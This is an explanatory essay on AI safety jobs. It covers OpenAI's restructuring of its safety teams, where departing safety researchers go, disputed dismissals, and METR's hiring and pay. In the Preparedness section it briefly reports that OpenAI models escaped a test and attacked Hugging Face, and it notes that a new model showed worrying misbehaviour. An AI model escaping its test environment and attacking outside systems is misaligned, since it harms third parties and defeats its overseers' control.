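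OpenAI may well have employed more policy staff at the end of this process than at the beginning, but it was looking for a different kind of person. A former White House adviser had better prospects there than before, while someone who had spent years studying how governments might oversee superhuman AI probably had worse ones. Whether that counts as a loss of safety jobs depends on whether the new staff worked mainly to reduce the dangers of AI or to represent the company, which can't be determined from their titles.

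At least one person did not consider a transfer an adequate replacement for the old job. A colleague of Brundage's had worked for almost three and a half years on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and whether AI systems might have feelings. After the team ended, this colleague resigned and told the rest of the staff that OpenAI no longer seemed to have a place for that kind of work.

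Brundage still argued that people should go to work at OpenAI, provided they took seriously how much their own behaviour would shape its culture. OpenAI also offered to support his outside research with money, computing credits and early access to models, though he had not yet decided whether he could accept without compromising his independence. The company was apparently willing to pay for some of this work after it stopped running a team to do it. If he had accepted, a count of OpenAI's staff would not have included his job, even though the company was supporting his work.

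### Mission Alignment

Altman announced on September 25, 2024, that Joshua Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026, the company disbanded the team, transferred its seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

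The seven transfers are unusually well documented, but it is unclear whether they involved safety jobs. Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as apparently the successor to Superalignment. But Superalignment did technical research on controlling AI systems, while Platformer describes a much broader purpose for Mission Alignment. Someone who mainly explained the company's mission to colleagues would not count as safety staff under a narrow definition. If all seven had jobs like that, the end of the team removed no safety jobs.

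The repeated changes could still harm the people and projects involved. Any project that Brundage handed to Mission Alignment in October 2024 needed another team about sixteen months later. Each time, a new manager had to decide whether to continue the project and its researcher had to make the case for it again, so a project could end without anyone announcing a decision to stop it.

Achiam's new post did not last long either. He told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving after nine years at the company.

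### The merger of safety and research

Achiam and Johannes Heidecke both told staff in the same week of July 2026 that they were leaving, Achiam first. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as an analyst in 2021 and had been head of safety systems since 2024. According to a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, obtained by Wired journalist Maxwell Zeff, all the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, would be interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

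Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training new models more often and releasing them sooner, which he wrote created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also repeated the company's usual argument for putting safety staff inside model development. His explanation does not suggest that OpenAI wanted fewer safety staff. He wrote that the demands on safety were still increasing, and that week the company had launched GPT-5.6, which OpenAI itself said showed worrying kinds of misbehaviour compared with earlier models.

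The merger created vacancies among the leaders. Jain filled Heidecke's post temporarily while the company looked for a permanent replacement, according to Stan, who adds that OpenAI had already put its safety organization under a research leader once in the previous two years. By mid-August a company spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". If she has the job permanently, OpenAI filled a senior vacancy from inside and outsiders lost a chance to compete for it. OpenAI would then have as many safety managers as before or one fewer, depending on whether her previous duties went to someone else, were shared out, or came with her.

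Two more senior people with related jobs left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization. One source told Axios that people saw the executive exits as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Most of the article is about business executives, so the source may not have meant the safety leaders.

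Bakalar's departure could matter more for jobs than the merger did. She was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, and she left within a year of joining. Unless OpenAI replaces her, that kind of job will have disappeared there without the company disbanding a team.

### Preparedness: two accounts of the same change

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The team has had trouble keeping a leader. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning, though the company told CNBC he would still do core safety work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare applications of AI. A company spokesperson said then that several teams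 were sharing the preparedness work.

About nine months later, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). On February 3, 2026, the company announced that it had hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

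Scandinaro held the post for about six months. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned its areas, including biological and cyber risks, to senior people in existing teams. The disbanding came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which summarizes the report, says Brockman defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

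An OpenAI spokesperson then denied the central claim, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) at first repeated the Financial Times account and mentioned "staff cuts". Engadget later apologized for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it.

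The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides also say that Scandinaro gave up the leadership. They differ on whether the people who do the work still form a team, which depends on things outsiders cannot see, such as whether they meet, plan and hire together. Brockman's reference to a restructuring fits poorly with the claim that only the leader changed, but he may have been describing the wider merger with research.

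This dispute matters less for the job market than it seems to, because on either account the specialists kept working, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro stayed too, and now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. That is close to one of the three subjects on the spokesperson's list, so he may still be doing preparedness work. In early August OpenAI slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold. Someone was evidently still assessing the risks, although the company has not said who decided to slow development.

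The only post that clearly changed is the head of preparedness, and its history shows that such a change may not be permanent. OpenAI apparently had no head of preparedness for about ten months, from Candela's move until Scandinaro's arrival, and spread the work over several teams, much as it does now. By Christmas 2025, however, it had decided it wanted a head after all, and it offered more than half a million dollars a year. The post may be empty again now, or OpenAI may have abolished it, and outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI advertised it again.

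People can also disagree about how many safety teams OpenAI has closed because the cases of Preparedness and Mission Alignment are uncertain. The Next Web counts three: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Adding Mission Alignment makes four. The count is two if one accepts OpenAI's denial about Preparedness and does not regard Mission Alignment as a safety team.

### Companies that cut the jobs outright

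Microsoft eliminated jobs outright in March 2023, when it laid off its whole ethics and society team as part of about 10,000 job cuts across the company. The team helped product designers apply Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in Microsoft. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules for responsible AI.

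The people who lost those jobs worked on the social effects of products, which many researchers would not call AI safety, but their case shows that a reorganization can be the first stage of a cut. In October 2022, the change at Microsoft looked much like those at OpenAI, because most of the staff moved to other teams and kept their jobs. Five months later, Microsoft laid off the seven people still in the original team, who were easy to cut because their group was small and separate. Someone reporting on a reorganization in the week it happens therefore cannot rule out later layoffs.

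Nobody has reported a second stage of this kind at OpenAI. The company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, but that did not necessarily remove their posts, because it could hire replacements.

Google and Meta have also dispersed members of safety and responsibility teams across their companies, according to Axios, and they defended this with the same argument as OpenAI. That argument is mostly about how well the work gets done, and it could be right or wrong even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

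### What a disbanding reveals about demand

OpenAI's disbanding of safety teams is weak evidence that it wanted to employ fewer people on safety at the pay it offered. In the two cases where the team's size is known, the company reassigned about 32 people and reportedly dismissed none. It was also still advertising safety jobs in July and September 2026, which an employer trying to shrink its safety staff would be unlikely to do.

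Neither the adverts nor the headcounts prove that the total number of safety jobs grew. Kokotajlo's count of 30 people in early 2024 covers only AGI safety, while the March 2026 estimate of about 200 seems to cover much more, so the difference between them is weak evidence of growth.

Disbandings are better evidence about the kind of safety work a lab wants. At OpenAI, the groups that clearly ended had broad or distant subjects: superhuman AI, the world's readiness for it, and the company's mission. Testing current models for particular dangers survived every change, whoever was in charge of it. This pattern gives a biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon little to fear, but a philosopher or policy researcher who studies the long-term future has more reason to worry. That researcher would be wise to ask which manager wants the work and what would happen to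 it if that manager left.

It is quite possible that OpenAI renamed the long-term research of Superalignment, whose members had technical skills that the research teams could use, and still does it in other teams. This seems less likely for AGI Readiness, given what Brundage's colleague wrote on leaving.

OpenAI could show whether its reorganizations removed safety jobs by publishing, without names, what each member of a disbanded team was mainly working on six months and a year later. Outsiders can do part of this themselves. For example, the Superalignment team released a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Outsiders could look up its authors, see which of them still work at OpenAI and check whether they have published on safety since. This would be more informative than the announcement that a team has ended, but it would be incomplete, because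 much of a lab's safety work never appears in a paper and OpenAI may have replaced some of the people who left.

The difference between a transfer and a resignation matters to other employers because it affects how many people apply for their jobs. When OpenAI moves 25 researchers to new teams, a nonprofit with a vacancy gains no applicants unless some of the researchers are unhappy enough to look elsewhere. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, about 14 experienced people left the company's AGI safety work in 2024, and most of them presumably wanted another job.

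## Where people go when they leave a lab's safety team

Other employers benefit from departures from a lab's safety team only if they hire the people who leave. Most of the best-documented leavers went to rival labs, new companies, government or nonprofits they founded themselves, and few joined existing nonprofits.

| Destination | Examples |
|---|---|
| Another lab | Jan Leike and John Schulman (OpenAI to Anthropic), Dylan Scandinaro (Anthropic to OpenAI) |
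| A new company | Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence), Lilian Weng and later Schulman (Thinking Machines Lab) |
| An existing nonprofit | Joe Benton (Anthropic to METR) |
| A new nonprofit | Beth Barnes (METR), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Miles Brundage (AVERI), Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards) |
| Government | Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung (Britain's AISI), Paul Christiano (the US government's AI institute, after founding a nonprofit) |
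| Out of the industry | Jacob Coxon (Anthropic), who did not work on safety |

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

The largest documented group left OpenAI in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, by Kokotajlo's count, the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 by August.

Goldman named eight people who had left: OpenAI co-founder Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Sutskever and Leike had left before them. Adding those two and Kokotajlo himself gives 11 names, compared with a drop of 14. Kokotajlo did not list the 30 people he counted, so the names may not match his count exactly. If OpenAI hired anyone new for this work during the year, more than 14 people must have stopped doing it.

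Goldman does not say where the seven besides Schulman went, though some may have joined Anthropic. Barnes later named 21 people at Anthropic who had once been on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but some of them had left years earlier to found Anthropic. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

Leike joined Anthropic the month he resigned, so other employers had little time to compete for him. Schulman followed in August 2024 but left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. Weng, who had been OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and also joined Thinking Machines Lab.

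Counts of these moves depend heavily on their date. Schulman, who moved twice, was a gain for Anthropic in December 2024 but a loss by March 2025. Moves to a company like Murati's are also hard to classify, because it develops its own AI models. A safety researcher who goes there may keep doing safety work or switch to product work, and it is often unclear from the job announcement which they will do.

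New companies can hire quickly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that Murati built a team of 60 and had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced the company in February 2025. She had left OpenAI only the previous autumn. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, to keep people from joining Sutskever's company. These figures are not specific to safety staff, and most jobs on Murati's team were probably not in safety.

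### Movement between labs

The moves to Anthropic fit a wider pattern. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, studied hiring across the technology industry in 2025. According to Nolan, it found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire also calculated that Anthropic still employed 80% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

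These figures cover engineers and other staff in general. Safety researchers are a small minority of them and could behave differently.

The first ratio is also ambiguous, because it could compare numbers of people or each person's chance of moving. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. If eight engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moves the other way, an engineer at OpenAI is only twice as likely to switch as one at Anthropic, because OpenAI has four times as many engineers. Anthropic is ahead on either reading, but by very different margins.

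OpenAI may have lost safety staff faster than other staff. By Kokotajlo's figures, its AGI safety staff shrank by 47% in less than a year. By SignalFire's, the company lost 33% of its recent hires over two years. The comparison is rough, since one figure covers a whole group and the other only newcomers. But members of a small team that loses its leaders and its name in the same month have unusual reasons to leave.

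Contracts can also affect where people go. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rival firms for six to 12 months after they leave, while paying them their normal salary. This slows moves to Anthropic. The ban doesn't necessarily stop anyone from joining a university or government institute, though taking another job might end the payments.

### Nonprofits that former lab staff founded

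Someone who leaves and founds an organization can create jobs for other people. The table shows how long this took in four cases. Its last column gives the earliest date with public evidence of work for anyone besides the founders, though some of the organizations may have hired sooner.

| Organization | Founder left OpenAI | Organization began or became public | Evidence of work for others |
|---|---|---|---|
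| METR | 2022 | 2022, inside another nonprofit | A growing team by 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2024 | By April 2025 | Several co-authors by April 2025 |
| AVERI | October 2024 | January 2026 | Inviting applicants by April 2026 |
| Guidelight AI Standards | By January 2025 | By May 2026 | A member of research staff by August 2026 |

AVERI and Guidelight took about a year and a half to produce visible jobs. That is too slow for colleagues who leave a lab at the same time as the founder and need a salary within a few months. Such nonprofits are more likely to employ people who leave later.

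METR is the oldest of the four. It started as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, and later became independent. In a 2025 recruitment notice, METR called itself a "growing team" that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It also said several leading AI companies were building internal evaluation teams inspired by its work. If so, Barnes's departure from OpenAI indirectly created safety jobs at the labs, but METR did not say how many.

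Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project is a small group that forecasts how AI might develop. It published its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, a year after he left OpenAI.

The best information on size is for Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to employ 14 people for two years. The full budget is about $464,000 per person per year for salaries and all other costs. The money already raised would employ 14 people for about 14 months. To keep one researcher from joining Sutskever, OpenAI reportedly offered shares that could be worth more than AVERI's two-year budget.

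AVERI later invited policy and engineering applicants through Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Expression of Interest*, promising "highly competitive non-profit compensation". METR promises more on its careers page, where it describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

Built In Vancouver's company profile, *AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)*, lists 14 employees. AVERI may have filled all its planned posts in its first year, or the profile may just repeat the planned number. In September 2026 it was still looking for someone to work remotely in Canada, according to Built In Vancouver's *Security Research Engineer*. The post is listed as entry-level, but the person hired would lead the institute's cybersecurity strategy, so few recent graduates would have much chance.

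Brundage hopes to create an auditing profession much larger than his institute. He told Kahn that AVERI would develop standards for auditing AI companies but leave the audits to others, such as accounting firms or startups. One of AVERI's research posts may still include pilot audits. He imagines audit teams of auditors, specialists who break into systems to find weaknesses, staff from safety nonprofits and perhaps an academic. Insurers, investors or governments could create these jobs by demanding audits. Kahn adds that few people have the right mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away.

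Some of AVERI's money comes from current and former employees of frontier labs, though not from executives. Lab salaries can therefore fund outside safety jobs even when the donors stay at the labs. METR refuses such donations.

Steven Adler led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reported his departure in January of that year, and MATS's *Steven Adler* describes a period when he worked as an independent researcher. He then founded Guidelight, which aims to improve the safety practices of frontier labs, with Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI. A Wired article from May 2026, which the advocacy group Encode reproduces, calls Guidelight a new nonprofit with private donors. By then, Guidelight had signed a letter warning SpaceX's investors about the safety record of xAI, the AI lab SpaceX had bought.

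The MATS page *Joseph Kwon (Joe)* shows that Guidelight employs researchers besides its founders. Before joining, Kwon worked on AI governance and the risks of advanced AI at nonprofits, and on machine-learning safety at MIT.

Former Google researchers have also set up a nonprofit, Sampura Research, which plans to combine people and AI in a system that checks the work of other AI. It has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. That is close to AVERI's budget, so Sampura could perhaps support a team of similar size.

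### Moves into government

Irving and Leung took their lab experience to Britain's AISI. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded ARC, then worked for the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he sits on, describes him as a senior technical adviser at the center who has worked on testing frontier models, including for national security risks.

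Recording only Christiano's first move would count him as a gain for nonprofits and leave out both his years in government and his return to OpenAI as an overseer, a role outside its safety teams.

People who join a government institute usually fill existing posts, so they directly create fewer jobs than founders do. But an experienced researcher can make further hiring possible by supervising junior staff.

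### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly passed confidential company information to an outside AI safety organization.

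From the start, OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of mishandling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9, it said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies", and it called their conduct a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe what they had shared.

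The researchers gave a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

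The accounts disagree more about whether the researchers were allowed to share the information they did than about whether they talked to outsiders. To judge that, an outsider would need to see Korbak's messages to METR, the material Balesni shared and the instructions both had received. A researcher could break a rule in good faith, and a company could enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees who had become inconvenient.

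Three dismissals barely change the number of job seekers, but they may change which jobs look attractive. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on employees. Someone offered a job that involves working with outside evaluators now has good reason to ask, in writing, what they may share and who must approve it.

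This could also hurt evaluators, who need employees inside a lab to answer their questions. An employee who fears dismissal will probably say less. METR could use much of what the three researchers know, but it might hesitate to hire them because it depends on the labs for access to models.

Dismissed researchers also have less time to choose their next job than those who resign, such as Leike and Benton, who could arrange theirs before they left. A nonprofit that can make an offer quickly therefore has a better chance of recruiting someone who was dismissed.

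### Departures from Anthropic

Of the best-known people who left Anthropic's safety teams in 2026, Scandinaro went to a rival lab, Benton went to a nonprofit, and Sharma resigned without explaining why.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted wide attention, but he was not on a safety team. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes him as a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, when it learns from vast amounts of text. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. His departure therefore didn't open a safety job at Anthropic or add an applicant for safety jobs elsewhere.

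Coxon's views were close to those of people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People who agree about the risk can make opposite career decisions, so a lab's safety staff will not necessarily leave if they become more worried.

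### Why public lists give a distorted picture

Lists of departures overrepresent famous people, whose moves make the news, and people who leave in protest, who publish letters and give interviews to explain why. An engineer who leaves for better pay or to be near family may only update an online profile.

News coverage of Coxon's resignation is an example of this selection. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, mentioned two workers who had resigned from major developers over the industry's risks. Two is a plausible number of recent public protests, but far more people must leave these companies in an ordinary month. At SignalFire's retention rate of 80%, a lab that hired 1,000 people over two years would lose about 200 of them.

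Selection can also make one destination look more popular than it is. Suppose 40 people leave lab safety teams in a year, 10 for nonprofits and 30 for other companies. If reporters find 8 of the 10 who went to nonprofits, because most of them left in protest, but only 6 of the other 30, nonprofits will account for 57% of the public list, even though their true share is 25%.

Lists that leave out protests can have the opposite bias. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), which software compiled from public sources, contains 33 moves by 31 researchers between January 2025 and late August 2026. It covers only moves among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, and excludes anyone whose destination is unknown. These rules allow Schulman's move to Thinking Machines but exclude Benton's to METR. Someone using the list to study where safety staff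 go would conclude that they never join nonprofits or governments.

People who leave the field are probably the hardest to find. A bank or a school that hires a former safety researcher has little reason to tell AI journalists, and the researcher may have stopped publishing. The small number of documented exits from the field is therefore weak evidence that few people leave it.

A more reliable study would list everyone on a safety team on a given date and check what each was doing two years later. Kokotajlo's count came close because it started with a group of about 30 people rather than with news stories. If he or a former colleague listed those people and traced the roughly 14 who had left, outsiders could see how many went to rival labs, how many went to nonprofits or government, and how many stopped working on safety.

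## Whether lab hiring enlarges the field or moves people within it

Labs and other safety employers recruit from each other. When a lab fills 40 new safety jobs, the field gains 40 people only if every recruit is new to safety work or leaves a safety job that a newcomer then takes.

### Counting the gain

Suppose a lab hires H people for safety jobs, and a share s of them come from other safety employers. Those employers lose H × s people. If they replace a share r of their losses with people new to the field, they end up H × s × (1 − r) people short. The lab has gained H people, so the field as a whole grows by:

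H × [1 − s(1 − r)]

Suppose a lab hires 40 people, half from other safety employers (s = 0.5) and half new to the field. If the other employers replace 60% of the 20 people they lose with newcomers (r = 0.6), they hire 12 and end up 8 short. The field grows by 32, with 20 newcomers at the lab and 12 elsewhere. If the other employers replace nobody (r = 0), they end up 20 short and the field grows by only 20.

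The formula never gives a negative number, so by this measure lab hiring cannot shrink the field. The field stays the same size only if all the recruits come from other safety employers and nobody replaces them. The disagreement is about how much the field grows and how much other safety employers shrink.

Measuring r requires following each vacancy chain to its end, because when a lab hires someone from one employer, the newcomer who offsets that loss may join a different one.

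The formula also doesn't show whether the lab's hiring caused people to enter the field. If 10 of the lab's 20 newcomers would otherwise have joined nonprofits, and the nonprofits found nobody else to take their place, the lab's hiring added 22 people to the field in the first example, not 32.

### What a headcount hides

The other employers in that example have only 8 fewer people, but they lost 20 experienced people and hired 12 beginners. If the people who left had five years' experience each, these employers lost 100 years of experience. All of that experience stayed in the field and moved to the lab.

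Beginners also need help. If each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's week, the 12 newcomers take up the time of 2.4 experienced people. They need less help as they learn, but even an employer that replaces everyone it loses (r = 1) can get less done for a year or two.

### Why more money buys few people at first

The elasticity of labor supply measures how strongly the number of available workers responds to pay. It is the percentage rise in the number of workers divided by the percentage rise in pay. When a skill takes years to learn, the elasticity is low in the short run, because a higher salary offered this spring cannot produce an experienced research lead by autumn.

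Suppose 1,000 people work in a field for $200,000 each, and the elasticity of labor supply is 0.2. To attract 10% more people, employers have to raise pay by 50%, to $300,000. Total salaries rise from $200 million to $330 million. Of the extra $130 million, $100 million goes to the 1,000 people already in the field and $30 million to the 100 newcomers. An employer whose budget has not changed can now afford two-thirds as many people as before.

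In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) found this pattern among American scientists and engineers. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of researchers responds only weakly to pay. Using wage data from the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of US households, he found that government research spending raised wages significantly, especially for specialists in defence work such as physicists and aeronautical engineers.

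Anyone who assumes that research grows in proportion to spending will therefore overestimate what the money achieves, possibly by 30% to 50%, according to Goolsbee. If an estimate of 40 extra researchers were too high by that much, the true number would be between 27 and 31.

He also found that companies that received no government money had higher costs because they had to match the higher wages. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about his study, gives his example of computer manufacturers, which have to pay electrical engineers more when the government is hiring them too. A safety nonprofit faces much the same problem when a lab raises its offers. The article adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get a similar pay rise. By the same logic, a lab's demand for interpretability researchers should raise their pay much more than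 the pay of policy analysts.

The comparison with AI safety is loose. Goolsbee studied government spending and whole scientific professions, while AI safety is a small field beside the very large one of machine learning. Many machine-learning engineers could move into safety work within months if the pay and the work appealed to them, so the supply of capable beginners may respond to pay much more than the supply of physicists did. The supply of people who have already led safety research probably responds as little as the supply of physicists did, or less.

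The response should also grow with time, as people retrain and students choose different subjects. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, the economist Paul Romer (2001) asked whether public money should go to training scientists or to employing them. Labs do some of both. Anthropic, for example, pays for a fellowship as well as for staff.

### METR's shortage

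METR competes with the labs for researchers and, unlike most nonprofits, can raise pay to attract them. If money alone could solve the shortage, METR should be able to hire the people it needs.

In April 2026, METR had about 30 staff, too few to do all the work it thought important. In *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots, METR researcher Joel Becker said his colleagues had listed 20 or 30 problems at a retreat that seemed important to the world and that nobody else was likely to study. He thought METR could work on one or two of them that quarter, or three if it did extremely well. METR's president, Chris Painter, said in the same episode that labs were generally willing to give METR the access it asked for, but METR was turning down projects with them because it lacked the staff.

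Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider much the same that summer. According to 金融界, METR had 35 staff by early August, and Barnes wanted to make it many times larger. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage limited how many questions METR could study, particularly about how models reason internally.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors and covering March to June, is more positive. It attributes a successful round of hiring to "strong interest from candidates" and donors' generosity. METR recruited researchers from top PhD programmes, gave permanent jobs to some of its best contractors, and hired operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder.

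Both accounts come from people with a motive for giving them. Donors like to hear that their money is finding good people, and an interview about a staff shortage also serves as a job advert (Painter mentioned METR's careers page on air). But the accounts are compatible. Growing from about 30 people to 35 in four months is fast for a small organization, though far short of becoming many times larger. METR can hire, but it has fewer people than it needs for the work it wants to do.

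That work is likely to increase. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team has six people, according to Irwin (2026) in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. If four more companies made the same arrangement, five such teams would occupy 30 of METR's 35 staff. Irwin also reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring audits of AI companies, and that a bill in Massachusetts would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. She concludes that too few people have the right skills for such a demanding system, and that training more may take longer than many people expect.

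### Is the limit pay, skill or METR's requirements?

By 2026, both ends of METR's advertised pay range were about 80% higher than in one of its old adverts. The old advert offered researchers $158,000 to $276,000 and probably dates from late 2023, because it describes Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy as recent. A later advert, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, plus a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate. By 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* offered $286,000 to $503,000. In September, METR offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins, according to Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*.

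METR's staff grew over roughly the same period. It had about 20 people when it advertised for its first dedicated recruiter in an undated posting, *Technical Recruiter*. Higher pay probably helped, but METR was also becoming well known and public concern about AI was growing, so nobody can say how much of the growth was due to pay.

The table compares advertised pay for technical safety work.

| Employer | Post | Pay a year |
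|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researcher on biological and chemical risks | $295,000 to $445,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI safety | $174,000 to $253,000, plus shares |
| METR | Researcher | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| MATS | Researcher on its residency | $155,000 to $285,000 |
| AISI | Cyber and autonomous systems staff | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| European AI Office | Senior technical staff | $52,000 to $109,000 |

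METR's salary range for researchers starts above the top of Google DeepMind's and overlaps almost completely with OpenAI's. These posts differ in seniority, and one advert doesn't represent a whole company, but METR clearly isn't losing people to low salaries. Pay is an obvious obstacle for the two government bodies. Universities are also at a disadvantage, because a postdoctoral post, the usual first job after a doctorate, pays far less than the bottom of any American range in the table.

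METR cannot match the shares that labs offer. A researcher who takes $500,000 at METR over $400,000 plus $400,000 in shares at a lab gives up $300,000 a year. Painter still thinks more lab employees would come if governments set up a clear system of regulation, which would give METR's findings more force. He also hopes that researchers who have already made enough money at a lab will join, as a few have. If he is right, the labs' rising share prices make recruiting harder for METR now but will make it easier in a few years.

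Those shares can also restrict which companies a former lab researcher can evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. A former Anthropic researcher may know better than anyone where to look for problems there, but she would have to sell her shares before evaluating Anthropic or work on other companies' models.

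Skill is a more convincing explanation for the research posts. For its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job, METR wants people who can turn a confusing question into a useful result, notice subtle flaws in a method, write excellent papers and draw on experience of what makes frontier machine-learning research succeed or fail. Applicants do not need every skill on the list. The advertised range goes up to $503,000, and METR is willing to pay "much higher" for exceptional people, so it is probably short of candidates it wants rather than money. The advert was posted on March 10, 2026 and was still up in mid-May, but this is weaker evidence, because METR was sending all its research applicants through that one advert and had reason to keep it open however many people it hired.

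METR also offers $286,000 to $503,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job far more people can do than can lead a new line of safety research. The work is mainly running tests on models quickly and reliably, and improving the software for doing so. It requires strong engineering, speed and close attention to detail, while an understanding of research is only an advantage. If METR struggles to fill this job, a shortage of trained safety researchers cannot be the main reason.

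METR's other requirements narrow its choice of candidates further. Technical staff work from its office in Berkeley, California, three to five days a week, whereas an advert from about 2023 allowed remote work. Candidates usually go through some combination of a coding test, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests and trials where visa rules allow, and can probably sponsor a work visa, which makes applying easier. But having to move may still deter people with children at school in, say, Toronto or London.

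Barnes has also said that she keeps track of how many METR recruits were already doing safety work, because she does not want to pull people away from other good projects. This discourages METR from hiring many of the people who would need the least training.

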